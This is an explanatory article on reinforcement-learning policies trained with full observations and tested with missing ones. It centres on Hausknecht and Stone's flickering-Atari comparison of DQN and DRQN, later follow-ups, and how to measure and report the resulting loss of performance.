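# Reinforcement-learning policies trained under full observation and tested under partial observation

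## What do full and partial observation mean for a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an input, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns the agent's input into an action or into probabilities over actions. The policy is now usually a neural network. Researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average sum of the rewards it collects in a run, usually with each reward multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

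Developers often train a policy on complete input, typically in a simulator, and then run it where parts of the input go missing, for example because a camera drops frames, a thermometer works loose, or one object passes behind another. By then the policy has usually stopped learning. Researchers have mostly used video games and simulated robots to study how much of its return the policy loses.

### States and observations

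The standard model of a fully observed task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, write it as a 4-tuple (S, A, P, R), where S is the set of possible world states, A is the set of actions, P gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, and R gives the reward. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier steps don't help predict what comes next, so an agent that sees the state gains nothing by remembering them.

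Pong, the table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, shows how easily this condition fails. The console's 128 bytes of memory fully describe the state of an Atari game, but a player sees only the screen. One Pong screen shows where the ball and the paddles are but not the ball's velocity, and the right paddle movement depends on which way the ball is travelling. Four consecutive screens show both position and velocity. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the best-known early Atari agent, takes four screens as its input, and Hausknecht and Stone could not find a game among the 49 in DQN's original test set that remained partially observable with that input. Pong is therefore an MDP for a network that takes four screens at a time but not for one that takes a single screen, so full observation depends on the agent's input as well as the task.

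The single-screen case adds two parts to the model, the set of possible observations Ω and the observation function O. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a 6-tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O). The world still has a state s, but the agent receives an observation o drawn from the distribution O(s). In single-screen Pong, O turns the contents of the console's memory into a picture, and many different memory contents give the same picture. Some papers add a starting distribution and the discount factor to the tuple, and some let the observation depend on the last action as well as on the state. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missingness-MDPs* that the dependence on the action adds no generality, since one can count the last action as part of the state.

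When a policy is trained in a simulator that shows the full state and then used with faulty sensors, S, A, P and R stay the same. Only O changes, and the policy is not updated to match. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) analyzes this situation, which can arise when a camera loses its calibration, to find how far the observation function can drift before a fixed policy's value drops below a chosen threshold.

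### Why the policy needs a history

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, state the difficulty as an inequality:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, a_t) \neq \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, a_t, \ldots, o_0, a_0)$$

Under partial observation, the whole history predicts the next observation and reward better than the latest observation and action do. A policy that ignores the history can't use this extra information. In Pong, when the policy sees only a single screen, the missing information is the ball's direction.

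Histories grow without limit, so theorists replace them with a summary, the belief: a probability distribution over states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that an agent acting on it does as well as one that stores the full history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

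The sum is the probability of each next state, based on the old belief and the task's dynamics. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely.

Suppose each Pong screen is visible with probability q, the observability level, and black otherwise, independently of everything else. Full observation is q = 1. A black screen has the same probability, 1 − q, in every state, so the factor O(o | s′) is constant and drops out of the belief update. The agent then updates its belief by moving the ball along its predicted path. The belief spreads out only when something unpredictable happens, such as a return by the opponent, and the next visible screen narrows it again. Wendland and colleagues prove more generally that belief updates do not require the missingness probabilities as long as the chance that a feature goes missing does not depend on values the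 agent cannot see. An agent that tracked beliefs exactly and recognised black screens as missing ones could therefore update its beliefs correctly at any q. Its choice of action can still depend on q, because q affects which beliefs it can expect to hold later; an agent that expects many black screens, for example, has reason to move the paddle early.

Exact beliefs are rarely practical. Computing them requires models of the task and the sensors, and even with both, finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general. An article on the AI research site AIhub divides the agent's job into inference (estimating the current state from the history) and control (acting well on that estimate). In deep reinforcement learning, one network commonly learns both together, and designs differ in how much history the network receives.

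A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current input alone. Frame stacking enlarges that input to a fixed number of recent observations, such as the four screens DQN uses. Four screens are enough for ordinary Pong. When q = 0.5, however, a stack of four contains fewer than two visible screens 31% of the time, and no network can work out the ball's velocity from fewer than two. With a stack of ten, this happens only about 1% of the time. Hausknecht and Stone accordingly gave their stacking network ten screens when they trained it on flickering Pong.

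A recurrent policy takes one observation at a time and carries an internal state from step to step. Tao and colleagues write this as

$$m_t = \mu(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1})$$

where m is the memory and μ is a function that training adjusts. For their recurrent agent, the Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN), Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer whose gates regulate what it keeps and what it overwrites, and cut the input to a single screen. Training reached back through ten steps, the same stretch of history as the ten-screen stack. In use, an LSTM has no fixed cut-off: a trace of an older screen can persist if training has made it useful. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes such layers as implicit estimators of the belief state, a fair description of their role, though nothing in the training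 guarantees that the estimate is good. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, stand closer to frame stacking, since they read a window of fixed length, but they learn which entries in the window to weight.

### Ways of hiding information

Flicker hides the whole observation at randomly chosen steps. Hausknecht and Stone introduced it for Atari with q = 0.5, and *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) applied it at the same level to MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies. Papers often report the probability that the observation is hidden, not the probability that it is visible. For example, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) sets the whole state to zero with probability 0.2, so the observability level is 0.8.

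Masking hides some features, either permanently or at random with a fresh draw for each feature at each step. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) uses a common permanent form, in which the agent sees only the positions of a simulated body or only its velocities. Hiding velocities is a mild handicap because, as Tao and colleagues remark, the agent can recover them from a few past positions. Such tasks seem to need only simple memory. Across seven observation settings, agents reached a return of 791.8 when the recurrent layer's weights stayed fixed and the rest of the network learned, against 831.9 when the recurrent layer was trained too.

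Real sensors tend to fail and stay failed for a while. The usual model is a chain with two states, working and failed, and a fixed probability per step of passing from one to the other. In the long run the sensor works for a share of the time equal to

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{recover}}}{p_{\text{fail}} + p_{\text{recover}}}$$

and an outage lasts 1/p_recover steps on average. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) shows why q alone is a thin description. One of its scenarios has a failure probability of 1% and a recovery probability of 5%, and another has 0.1% and 0.5%. Both give q = 0.83, but the average outage lasts 20 steps in one and 200 in the other. Independent flicker at that level would produce gaps of 1.2 steps. A four-screen stack copes with most gaps of that size, whereas 20 black screens in a row leave it with nothing.

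When a paper calls outages "persistent", that description therefore needs checking against the numbers. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful refinement by grouping sensors that share, say, a power line. A sensor works only while both it and its group are up. With the paper's settings, each sensor is up about 61% of the time. But failed groups recover with probability 0.9 at every step, so an outage averages about 1.1 steps, shorter than the 1.6 steps that independent flicker would give at the same q. The experiments test frequent, brief losses of whole sensor groups, not long outages. *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent sensing, criticizes most earlier work for not modeling outages correlated in time.

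Cropping removes a fixed region of the picture. Tao and colleagues crop the inventory from the screen of Crafter, a survival game, so that the agent has to remember what it is carrying. Occlusion hides whatever is behind a wall or too far away. Assigning a q to either is awkward, because a cropped inventory is never visible and the visibility of an object behind a wall changes as the agent moves.

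Occlusion also breaks the assumption that made black screens uninformative. Wendland and colleagues borrow three categories from the statistics of missing data and illustrate them with a doctor who reads a patient's temperature and heart rate. If a loose thermometer loses readings, they are missing completely at random. If the displayed temperature affects whether the heart rate gets recorded, the heart rate is missing at random, which, despite the name, means that the gaps depend only on visible values. If the temperature affects whether it gets recorded itself, the data are missing not at random, and a gap is evidence about the patient. Similarly, if a fault in Pong blackened the screen mainly when the ball was near the left edge, a black screen would be evidence of where the ball was, and a policy could in principle use it.

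Noise alters an observation without removing it, typically by adding a random number to each feature, so every reading is present but inexact. In the model of Wendland and colleagues, each feature is either exact or marked as missing, which keeps missing data distinct from noise. Many experiments blur this distinction by representing a missing feature as zero, which may also be a legitimate reading. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues deal with this by giving the network an extra input that marks which sensors are down. Without such a mark, the network processes a zeroed joint angle as a wrong angle rather than a missing one, and the experiment measures something between hiding and noise. The problem mostly doesn't arise in Pong, since no normal screen of the game is entirely black.

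### Four pairings of training and test

J(π, q) denotes the expected return of policy π at observability level q. Policy π₁ is trained at full observation, and π_q at some lower level q. Testing each policy at both levels gives four combinations of training and test conditions.

| Training | Test | Return | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | J(π₁, 1) | How well does the policy do when nothing is missing? |
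| full | partial | J(π₁, q) | How much of that performance is left when observations disappear and the policy cannot adapt? |
| partial | partial | J(π_q, q) | How well can a policy do if it has practised with the same share missing? |
| partial | full | J(π_q, 1) | Does a policy that learned with gaps benefit when the gaps close? |

In a full-to-partial test, a policy is trained under full observation and tested under partial observation. A partial-to-full test does the reverse, and a matched test uses partial observation at the same level q in both phases. Full observation here means only that the experimenter hides nothing further. DRQN receives a single screen at a time, so Pong is a POMDP for it even at q = 1, and it has to learn to use its memory during ordinary training. Hausknecht and Stone tested both directions, and their recurrent agent kept more of its score than the frame-stacking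 agent in the full-to-partial test.

Matched tests are common but easy to misread. Jeen and colleagues trained agents on flickering states at q = 0.8 and tested them under the same flicker, comparing agents with and without memory. A good score in such a test shows that some policy can do well with the remaining observations and that the training method can find it. It gives no direct evidence about transfer, because J(π_q, q) and J(π₁, q) are returns of two different policies. Two networks with identical scores on ordinary Pong could respond differently to a black screen. A network trained at q = 0.5 has received a black screen on about half of its steps, and every point it lost during a gap pushed its weights towards tracking the ball through gaps. A network trained at q = 1 has never received one, so its response is untrained, and the paddle may hold still or run to a corner.

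The matched score is at most a rough ceiling. If training at level q has found nearly the best policy that a given kind of network can represent, no policy of that kind will do much better at that level, including one trained at q = 1. In practice, training often doesn't find such a policy. Tao and colleagues found that for some simulated bodies, including a walker with its velocities hidden, recurrent agents with masked input outscored memoryless agents that received every feature. Differences in network design and in how well each training run went outweighed the missing information.

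## What happened when Atari agents trained on full screens were tested on flickering ones?

Hausknecht and Stone compared the frame-stacking DQN with the recurrent DRQN on flickering Atari games. When trained on full screens and tested on flickering ones, both agents lost much of their scores, but DRQN lost less. In the other tests, however, DRQN's advantage depended heavily on the game.

### How the two agents work

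Both agents use Q-learning. For a state s and an action a, the network estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. To play, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. To learn, it takes a recorded step, in which action a led from state s to state s′ and earned reward r, and computes a target:

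$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))². The target y comes from Q̂, an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes every 10,000 updates. If the same network supplied both the estimate and the target, every update would also move the target, and learning could oscillate or diverge. The algorithm samples the recorded steps at random from a replay memory, which held up to 400,000 steps in these experiments.

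DQN's input is a stack of greyscale screens, each 84 × 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in the stack, a fully connected layer of 512 units combines them, and an output layer gives one Q-value per action. Because the stack covers several moments, a convolutional filter can respond directly to motion, such as a ball moving up and to the left.

DRQN replaces the fully connected layer with an LSTM that also has 512 units. A single screen does not show velocity, so the LSTM has to estimate it across steps. Hausknecht and Stone chose this design after comparing four arrangements on the shooting game Beam Rider, which still turned out to be DRQN's worst game. Replacing the layer worked better than adding an LSTM on top of it, perhaps because it gave the LSTM direct access to the convolutional features.

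To train the LSTM, the algorithm picks a random point in a recorded episode, sets the LSTM's internal state to zero and runs the network forward for ten steps. It then passes the error back through all ten steps (backpropagation through time). Starting from zero makes it harder to learn dependencies longer than ten steps. Hausknecht and Stone also tried training on whole episodes, carrying the state forward, and got similar scores. They used random starting points for all their reported results.

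Each network trained for ten million updates. On the researchers' graphics card, a backward pass took 77.3 milliseconds for DRQN and 26.7 for a DQN with ten screens. At those speeds, the backward passes alone would take about nine days for DRQN and three for the DQN. Every 50,000 updates, the researchers had the current policy play ten episodes and averaged the scores. The tests below use the best policy from each series of evaluations.

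### Trained on full screens, tested with screens missing

The full-to-partial test covered nine games: Asteroids, Beam Rider, Bowling, Centipede, Chopper Command, Double Dunk, Frostbite, Ice Hockey and Ms. Pacman. Hausknecht and Stone took the highest-scoring DRQN and DQN policies from the ordinary versions and ran them on flickering versions, which replaced each hidden screen with an all-zero image. For each observability level, they expressed the score as a percentage of the original score and averaged the percentages over the nine games, producing one degradation curve for each kind of agent.

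DRQN's curve lies above DQN's at every level of flicker. The paper doesn't tabulate the points on the curves, but the version of the chart in Hausknecht and Stone's slides has a horizontal axis from q = 0.1 to q = 0.9 and a vertical axis from 0.2 to 0.7 of the original score. These approximate limits suggest that, on average, neither kind of agent kept much more than 70% of its score even with nine in ten screens visible, and neither fell far below 20% with one in ten visible. Losing a tenth of the screens therefore seems to have lowered the average score by around 30% or more.

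Part of that initial drop may have a cause other than flicker. With an evaluation every 50,000 updates, each training run produced 200 average scores, and the highest of 200 noisy averages usually overstates how well the policy plays. If Hausknecht and Stone used it as the original score, the same policy would probably have scored below 100% in new episodes with every screen visible. They don't say whether they measured the score again. The selection affects both agents, so it casts more doubt on the size of the drop than on the order of the curves.

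Without separate curves for each game, the average also doesn't show whether DRQN kept more of its score than DQN on most games or only on a few. On full screens, DRQN scored 2,875 on Frostbite and DQN scored 519, so the two curves start from policies with very different skills. Two of the nine games have negative scores, and a percentage of the original score has no clear meaning for them.

### How many screens did the DQN receive?

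The two agents may also have had different amounts of history. DRQN was trained on sequences of ten steps. If the DQN in the nine-game test saw the standard four screens, it could have retained a smaller share of its score because its history was shorter, rather than because it lacked recurrence.

The DQN in this test most likely received ten screens. Hausknecht and Stone call it only "DQN" in the paper, but in their slides they label it "10-frame DQN", next to a "10-frame DRQN", in the score tables for both the standard and the flickering games. The policies in the full-to-partial test came from the standard games. In the paper's abstract, they also describe comparing agents with the same length of history. This evidence is indirect, because the legend of the full-to-partial chart gives no frame count.

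The number of stacked screens matters because a longer stack is more likely to contain the two visible screens needed to estimate a velocity, but also more likely to contain a black screen. At q = 0.3, a four-screen stack has fewer than two visible screens 65% of the time, compared with 15% for a ten-screen stack. But each black screen stays in a ten-screen stack for ten steps, so at q = 0.9, 65% of ten-screen stacks contain at least one, compared with 34% of four-screen stacks. A network trained on full screens has never received such an input, so when few screens are missing, a ten-screen DQN could even do worse than a four-screen DQN.

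An LSTM has no fixed cut-off on its history during play, so DRQN may have had more to draw on than even a ten-screen DQN would. Hausknecht and Stone mention earlier work in which LSTMs trained on short sequences went on to handle longer ones. The test is still fair in the amount of history available during training.

### Trained and tested with half the screens missing

Hausknecht and Stone first both trained and tested a four-screen DQN, a ten-screen DQN and a DRQN on Pong at q = 0.5, a task they named Flickering Pong. The score in Pong is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 wins, so scores run from −21 to 21. The ten-screen DQN did better than the four-screen one but still had trouble reaching a positive score. DRQN regularly scored above 10.

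To see what the networks had learned, they looked for the screens that most strongly activated individual units. In the ten-screen DQN, most filters in the first convolutional layer responded to the paddle. Filters in the second layer responded to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all those in the third responded to combinations of ball and paddle, such as a deflection. The DQN could therefore detect velocity despite the flicker, though perhaps less reliably than in ordinary Pong. Individual LSTM units in DRQN responded to events that unfold over several steps: the agent missing the ball, or the ball bouncing off a paddle or a wall.

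On Pong alone, recurrence appears to have a large advantage. Hausknecht and Stone then trained both agents on flickering versions of the nine other games. The table gives the agents' average scores alongside the full-screen scores.

| Game | DRQN, full screens | DQN, full screens | DRQN, half hidden | DQN, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
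| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

With half the screens hidden, the difference between the agents' scores was statistically significant in only two games. DRQN scored 22 points more than DQN at Pong, and DQN scored more than twice as much as DRQN at Beam Rider. On full screens, DRQN was ahead on Frostbite and Double Dunk and behind on Beam Rider. It led on Frostbite because, after about 12,000 episodes, it learned to finish the first level reliably and its score jumped. That lead disappeared when half the screens were hidden.

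Hausknecht and Stone concluded that Pong was an outlier among their games and that recurrence gave "no systematic benefit" over stacking screens. Another version of their paper ends with the broader claim that recurrent agents outperform screen-stacking agents on partially observable tasks when both have the same amount of history. The scores from the ten games support the narrower conclusion. Hausknecht and Stone did not determine which features of Pong and Frostbite had helped DRQN.

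On the seven games in the table with positive scores, agents trained with half their screens blacked out kept an average of 73% (DRQN) and 86% (DQN) of the same kind of agent's full-screen score. Centipede alone raises these rough averages by eight to ten percentage points. Policies trained on full screens kept about the same share when only a tenth of the screens were missing. On most of these games, much of the loss in the full-to-partial test therefore probably came from a lack of practice with black screens, since the remaining screens held enough information for a much better score. Beam Rider is an exception, because both agents lost at least three-quarters of their score there even with practice.

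DRQN kept more of its score than DQN when neither had been trained with flicker, but DQN kept more on average when both had. Scores from agents trained and tested with flicker are therefore a poor guide to how agents trained on full screens will perform when tested with flicker.

### More screens than in training

In the partial-to-full test, Hausknecht and Stone tested the best policies from Flickering Pong at different observability levels without further training. DRQN's score rose as more screens became visible and was nearly perfect when all were visible. The ten-screen DQN's score peaked slightly above q = 0.5, the level at which it had trained, then fell as more screens became visible.

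Extra visible screens can only add information, so the DQN's decline must come from how its network responds to them. During training at q = 0.5, all ten screens in its input stack were visible about once in a thousand steps, so ordinary Pong was unfamiliar to the network. DRQN received one screen at a time, and half of those were visible in training. Long unbroken runs of visible screens were also new to it, but they did not hurt its score.

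This result is easier to interpret than the nine-game average in some respects, because it concerns individual policies on a single game, the scores need no conversion to percentages, and the paper states the number of screens for each DQN. But the game is Pong, where DRQN was already far ahead at the training level. Hausknecht and Stone do not report the same test for the other nine games, so this result does not show whether DRQN also improves with extra screens on a game like Beam Rider, where it starts behind.

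### What the recurrent network does while the screen is black

When the screen goes black, a network could estimate where the ball has gone, or it could keep what it computed from the last visible screen. To distinguish between these, Hausknecht and Stone had the flicker-trained DRQN play ten games of Flickering Pong and recorded the activations (numerical outputs) of its LSTM layer at each step. They then ran the same network over the same ten games with every screen revealed. If the network could infer the hidden state of the game, its activations during a gap should resemble those it produces when the screen is visible. They repeated the analysis for the ten-screen DQN, using its fully connected layer.

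They measured the difference between two sets of activations u and v as

$$E(u, v) = \frac{1}{2|u|}\,\lVert u - v \rVert_2^2$$

where |u| is the number of units, 512 for both networks. The distance between hidden-screen and visible-screen activations was much smaller for DRQN than for DQN. That comparison is hard to interpret by itself, because the two layers work on different scales. An LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so E can never exceed 2 for DRQN, while the vertical axis of the DQN chart extends to 3.5. The DQN's activations might also just change more from one step to the next.

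The loss ratio corrects for this. Let h^O_t be the activations at step t with flicker and h^S_t the activations at the same step with the screen revealed. Let A_i be the set of steps at which the last i screens were all black, so that the network last received a visible screen at step t − i. Then

$$\text{Loss Ratio}_i = \frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{t \in A_i} \frac{E(h^S_t, h^O_t)}{E(h^O_t, h^O_{t-i})}$$

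The numerator measures how far the activations are from where they would be if the screen were visible. The denominator measures how far they have moved since the last visible screen. To see how the ratio behaves, write r for the actual movement since that screen and d for the movement that would have brought the activations exactly to h^S_t. Each term in the sum is then

$$\frac{\lVert d - r \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

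If the network infers the hidden screen perfectly, r equals d and the ratio is 0. If the activations barely move while the game goes on, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio becomes very large. If they move straight towards the right place but only get halfway, the ratio is 1.

DRQN had a lower loss ratio than DQN for gaps of every length. Its ratio was about 1, meaning that its activations during a gap were about as far from the visible-screen activations as from those at the last visible screen. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that DRQN cannot fully infer the game's hidden state but does more than preserve its old activations.

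The halfway interpretation is plausible, but the ratio would also be near 1 if the activations made a large jump in an irrelevant direction, because r would then be much larger than d. Ruling this out would require a third distance, between the visible-screen activations and those at the last visible screen, which the paper does not report. DRQN's high score on Flickering Pong makes irrelevant jumps unlikely as the main explanation, since an agent that lost track of the ball in every gap would struggle to win.

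Part of the DQN's result follows from its design, because after ten black screens in a row its whole input is black and its activations cannot depend on the game. DRQN still has its internal state at that point. The analysis also covers only networks trained with flicker. A DRQN trained on full screens has never had to carry information across black screens, so these measurements don't explain why it kept more of its score in the nine-game test.

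### Later tests on flickering Atari

In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) repeated several of the flicker tests with an extended version of DRQN, the Action-specific Deep Recurrent Q-Network (ADRQN). ADRQN receives its last action along with each screen because the belief update needs that action to predict the next state. In Pong, when the screen is black, the agent's last action is the only new evidence about where its paddle is.

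Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent can't reconstruct its past actions from its observations alone, because training cuts the record to ten steps, which is too short. They accept that an agent with a fixed policy and a complete record could do so in principle, which would make the action redundant. During training, their agents also took a random action at least a tenth of the time, and no fixed rule can recover a random action.

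On full screens, ADRQN, DRQN and DDRQN scored about the same. DDRQN is a recurrent design that receives past actions, as ADRQN does, but does not pair each one with its observation. When the agents were trained and tested with half the screens hidden, ADRQN scored 7.0 on Pong, compared with 1.6 for DRQN and 1.9 for DDRQN. On Frostbite, it scored 2,003, which was 87% of its full-screen score, compared with 674 for DRQN and 393 for DDRQN. On Asteroids and Double Dunk, it did not do meaningfully better than DDRQN.

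These experiments also provide a check on the 2015 scores. Zhu and colleagues' DRQN did well on full-screen Frostbite, scoring 2,412 points against 2,875 in the original experiment. But it scored 1.6 on Flickering Pong, against 12.1 for Hausknecht and Stone's DRQN, and −12.8 on full-screen Double Dunk, against −2. The later figures are averages over 50 games, and the two teams may have differed in other details. Even so, the ten-point gap on Pong is almost half the 22-point difference between DRQN and DQN that made Pong stand out. Hausknecht and Stone's significance tests do not establish how much a score would change with a new implementation or training run.

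Later tests by Zhu and colleagues supported the partial-to-full result more strongly than the full-to-partial one. They trained their agents at q = 0.5 and tested them at eleven levels from 0 to 1. On Pong, all three recurrent agents improved steadily as more screens became visible, as DRQN had in 2015. In the full-to-partial test, the scores of all three dropped sharply as fewer screens were visible, with ADRQN the least affected. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which DRQN's decline was gentle only compared with DQN's. But Zhu and colleagues did not test a frame-stacking DQN, so their results cannot confirm that a recurrent agent keeps more of its score than a stacking one.

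Later researchers have used flickering Atari mainly to compare ways of learning under partial observation. In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) showed agents one screen at a time and blanked each with probability 0.5. They suspected that an ordinary recurrent network remembers useful features or learns simple rules of thumb rather than computing anything like a belief. Their agent learns a model of the game and represents its belief as a set of weighted guesses about the current state. They report that it outperformed earlier recurrent approaches.

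To make the comparison fair, they first improved the recurrent baseline. They replaced Q-learning with a method that learns from the agent's current play. This kept the recurrent state approximately correct during training, whereas DRQN's training resets it to zero. They also passed errors back through more steps. In most cases, the improved baseline beat the scores Zhu and colleagues reported for ADRQN. Scores on flickering games therefore depend strongly on the training procedure, and a weak result from one recurrent agent is little evidence about recurrence in general.

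*Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022) compares a transformer with DRQN and DQN on navigation and memory tasks instead of flickering Atari games. Neither this paper nor the work by Zhu and colleagues repeated the nine-game comparison between a recurrent and a frame-stacking agent, so the evidence that DRQN degrades more gently than DQN on Atari still comes mainly from the 2015 experiment. Hausknecht and Stone published their code, and repeating the experiment with several training runs per game and a separate curve for each game would show how much the result depends on particular games.

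## How is the loss of performance measured?

A full-to-partial test measures how much a policy's return drops from J(π₁, 1), under full observation, to J(π₁, q), at observability level q. This drop depends on how the experimenter fills in missing observations, selects the policy and converts scores into percentages, and these choices can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Running the test

Hausknecht and Stone drew their nine-game Atari curves with a simple version of the test. A more careful version has five steps:

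1. Train several policies at q = 1, with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the chance events of training, so each seed produces a different policy.
2. Choose one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from each training run by a rule fixed in advance, and freeze its weights. A recurrent policy still updates its internal state as it plays, but it no longer learns.
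3. Run each frozen policy in new episodes at q = 1 to get its starting score.
4. Hide observations at a series of levels, such as q = 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, and run the same number of episodes at each.
5. Average the scores for each policy, then across policies, and plot the result against q with an interval that reflects how much the policies differ.

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, follows a similar protocol but corrupts the observations with random noise instead of gaps. It compares four variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Rodić trained each variant with five seeds on two tasks, simulated highway driving and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole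 on a moving cart. Each policy then played 100 episodes at each of six noise levels.

Running 100 episodes per policy reduces the noise in each policy's average score, but it doesn't make up for having only five policies. If the average scores have a standard deviation of s across policies, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24s either side of the mean with five policies. With 30, the number of seeds Tao and colleagues used for their benchmark results, it extends about 0.37s. Treating 500 episodes from five policies as 500 independent results would make the interval much too narrow.

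For ratios such as retention, a bootstrap is often a more convenient way to get a confidence interval than a formula. The researcher randomly draws policies from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Comparing two agents is more precise when both face the same pattern of gaps, so Rodić paired runs with the same seed and noise level.

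### Choices that change the curve

A network needs a number for every input, even when a sensor supplies none. *MEMBOT* has a typical rule, which replaces a missing observation with zeros:

$$\tilde{o}_t = m_t\, o_t + (1 - m_t)\,\mathbf{0}$$

Here m is 1 when the observation arrives and 0 when it doesn't, so the policy receives zeros in place of a missing observation. If the developer has rescaled every feature to average zero, a zero is a typical reading. Otherwise it may be an extreme one, and the same policy could lose much more of its score.

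Repeating the last value seen keeps the input realistic but can mislead the policy. In Pong, for example, receiving the same screen twice can make the ball appear to have stopped to a frame-stacking network. A flag that marks missing values removes this ambiguity in principle, but a policy trained at q = 1 has never received the flag set to "missing", so flags mainly help policies trained with missing values.

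Sometimes a rule outside the network determines what a controller does when observations are missing. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tests robot controllers while withholding observations with a probability between 0.35 and 0.70, so q ranges from 0.65 down to 0.30. During a gap, the controllers that plan only a short way ahead hold their position until the next observation arrives. The long-horizon version of the new method continues its planned actions, and the paper reports that it remains robust across the range. Part of its advantage may come from moving while the others wait. Letting the other controllers finish their latest plan during a gap would show how much.

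The value of q also doesn't specify what is hidden or for how long. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026), a paper on predictive models of patients, shows how much it can matter what is hidden. The researchers trained the models on complete records, hid data only at evaluation and filled the gaps with averages from the training data. The table gives the prediction errors for one seed.

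| Network | Nothing hidden | Half the time points hidden | Half the channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.175 | 0.592 | 0.510 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.196 | 0.584 | 0.910 |
| Transformer | 0.176 | 0.611 | 0.653 |

The recurrent network had the smallest error of the three when time points were missing and by far the largest when channels were missing. Reporting only that half the data was hidden therefore leaves out which kind was missing, which can determine the ranking. These networks only make predictions. A policy's mistakes also affect what it observes next, so its losses could build up in ways this experiment can't reveal.

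The same paper also shows why a network's own confidence cannot replace a measured score. The researchers estimated the transformer's uncertainty by randomly switching off units and recording how much its predictions varied. When half the time points were hidden, the transformer's error more than tripled, but its estimated uncertainty fell by more than half.

A sensible minimum is to report the average outage length along with q, and to plot separate curves for independent and persistent gaps.

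Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates the starting score, which may have happened in the nine-game Atari test. If 200 checkpoints are equally good, the best measured score exceeds their true score by about 2.7 standard errors on average. Running the chosen checkpoint again in new episodes removes this bias.

*Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) reports each agent's maximum reward and its average reward over the last quarter of training. The average describes what training typically produces, and the maximum describes what a developer could get by keeping the best checkpoint. Either can be a reasonable basis for a full-to-partial test if the same measure is used for every agent. Choosing the checkpoint that does best at low q is not reasonable, because that uses partial observations to select the policy.

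### Retention and negative scores

Retention is the score at level q divided by the score at full observation:

$$R(q) = \frac{J(\pi_1, q)}{J(\pi_1, 1)}$$

The percentage of performance retained puts games with very different scoring systems on one scale. It works best when a score of zero means that the agent achieved nothing. For example, in the robot tasks that *MEMBOT* takes from the MetaWorld benchmark, the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The paper reports that its agents kept 65–80% of their peak performance with half of the observations missing, compared with 10–30% for the baselines. But MEMBOT's training already includes missing observations, so its percentage doesn't measure transfer from full to partial observation.

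Many games have no such zero. Suppose a policy scores −2 with every screen visible and −14 with half of them hidden. The policy has become much worse, but

$$R = \frac{-14}{-2} = 7$$

so its retention is 700%. If a researcher averaged this game with eight others in which the policy kept 30%, the overall figure would be 104%, and a large loss would look like a slight gain.

Subtracting the score of random play solves the problem:

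$$R_{\text{floor}}(q) = \frac{J(\pi_1, q) - J_{\text{random}}}{J(\pi_1, 1) - J_{\text{random}}}$$

If random play scores −18 in this example, the policy's advantage over random play falls from 16 points to 4, so it retains 25% of that advantage. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change this percentage.

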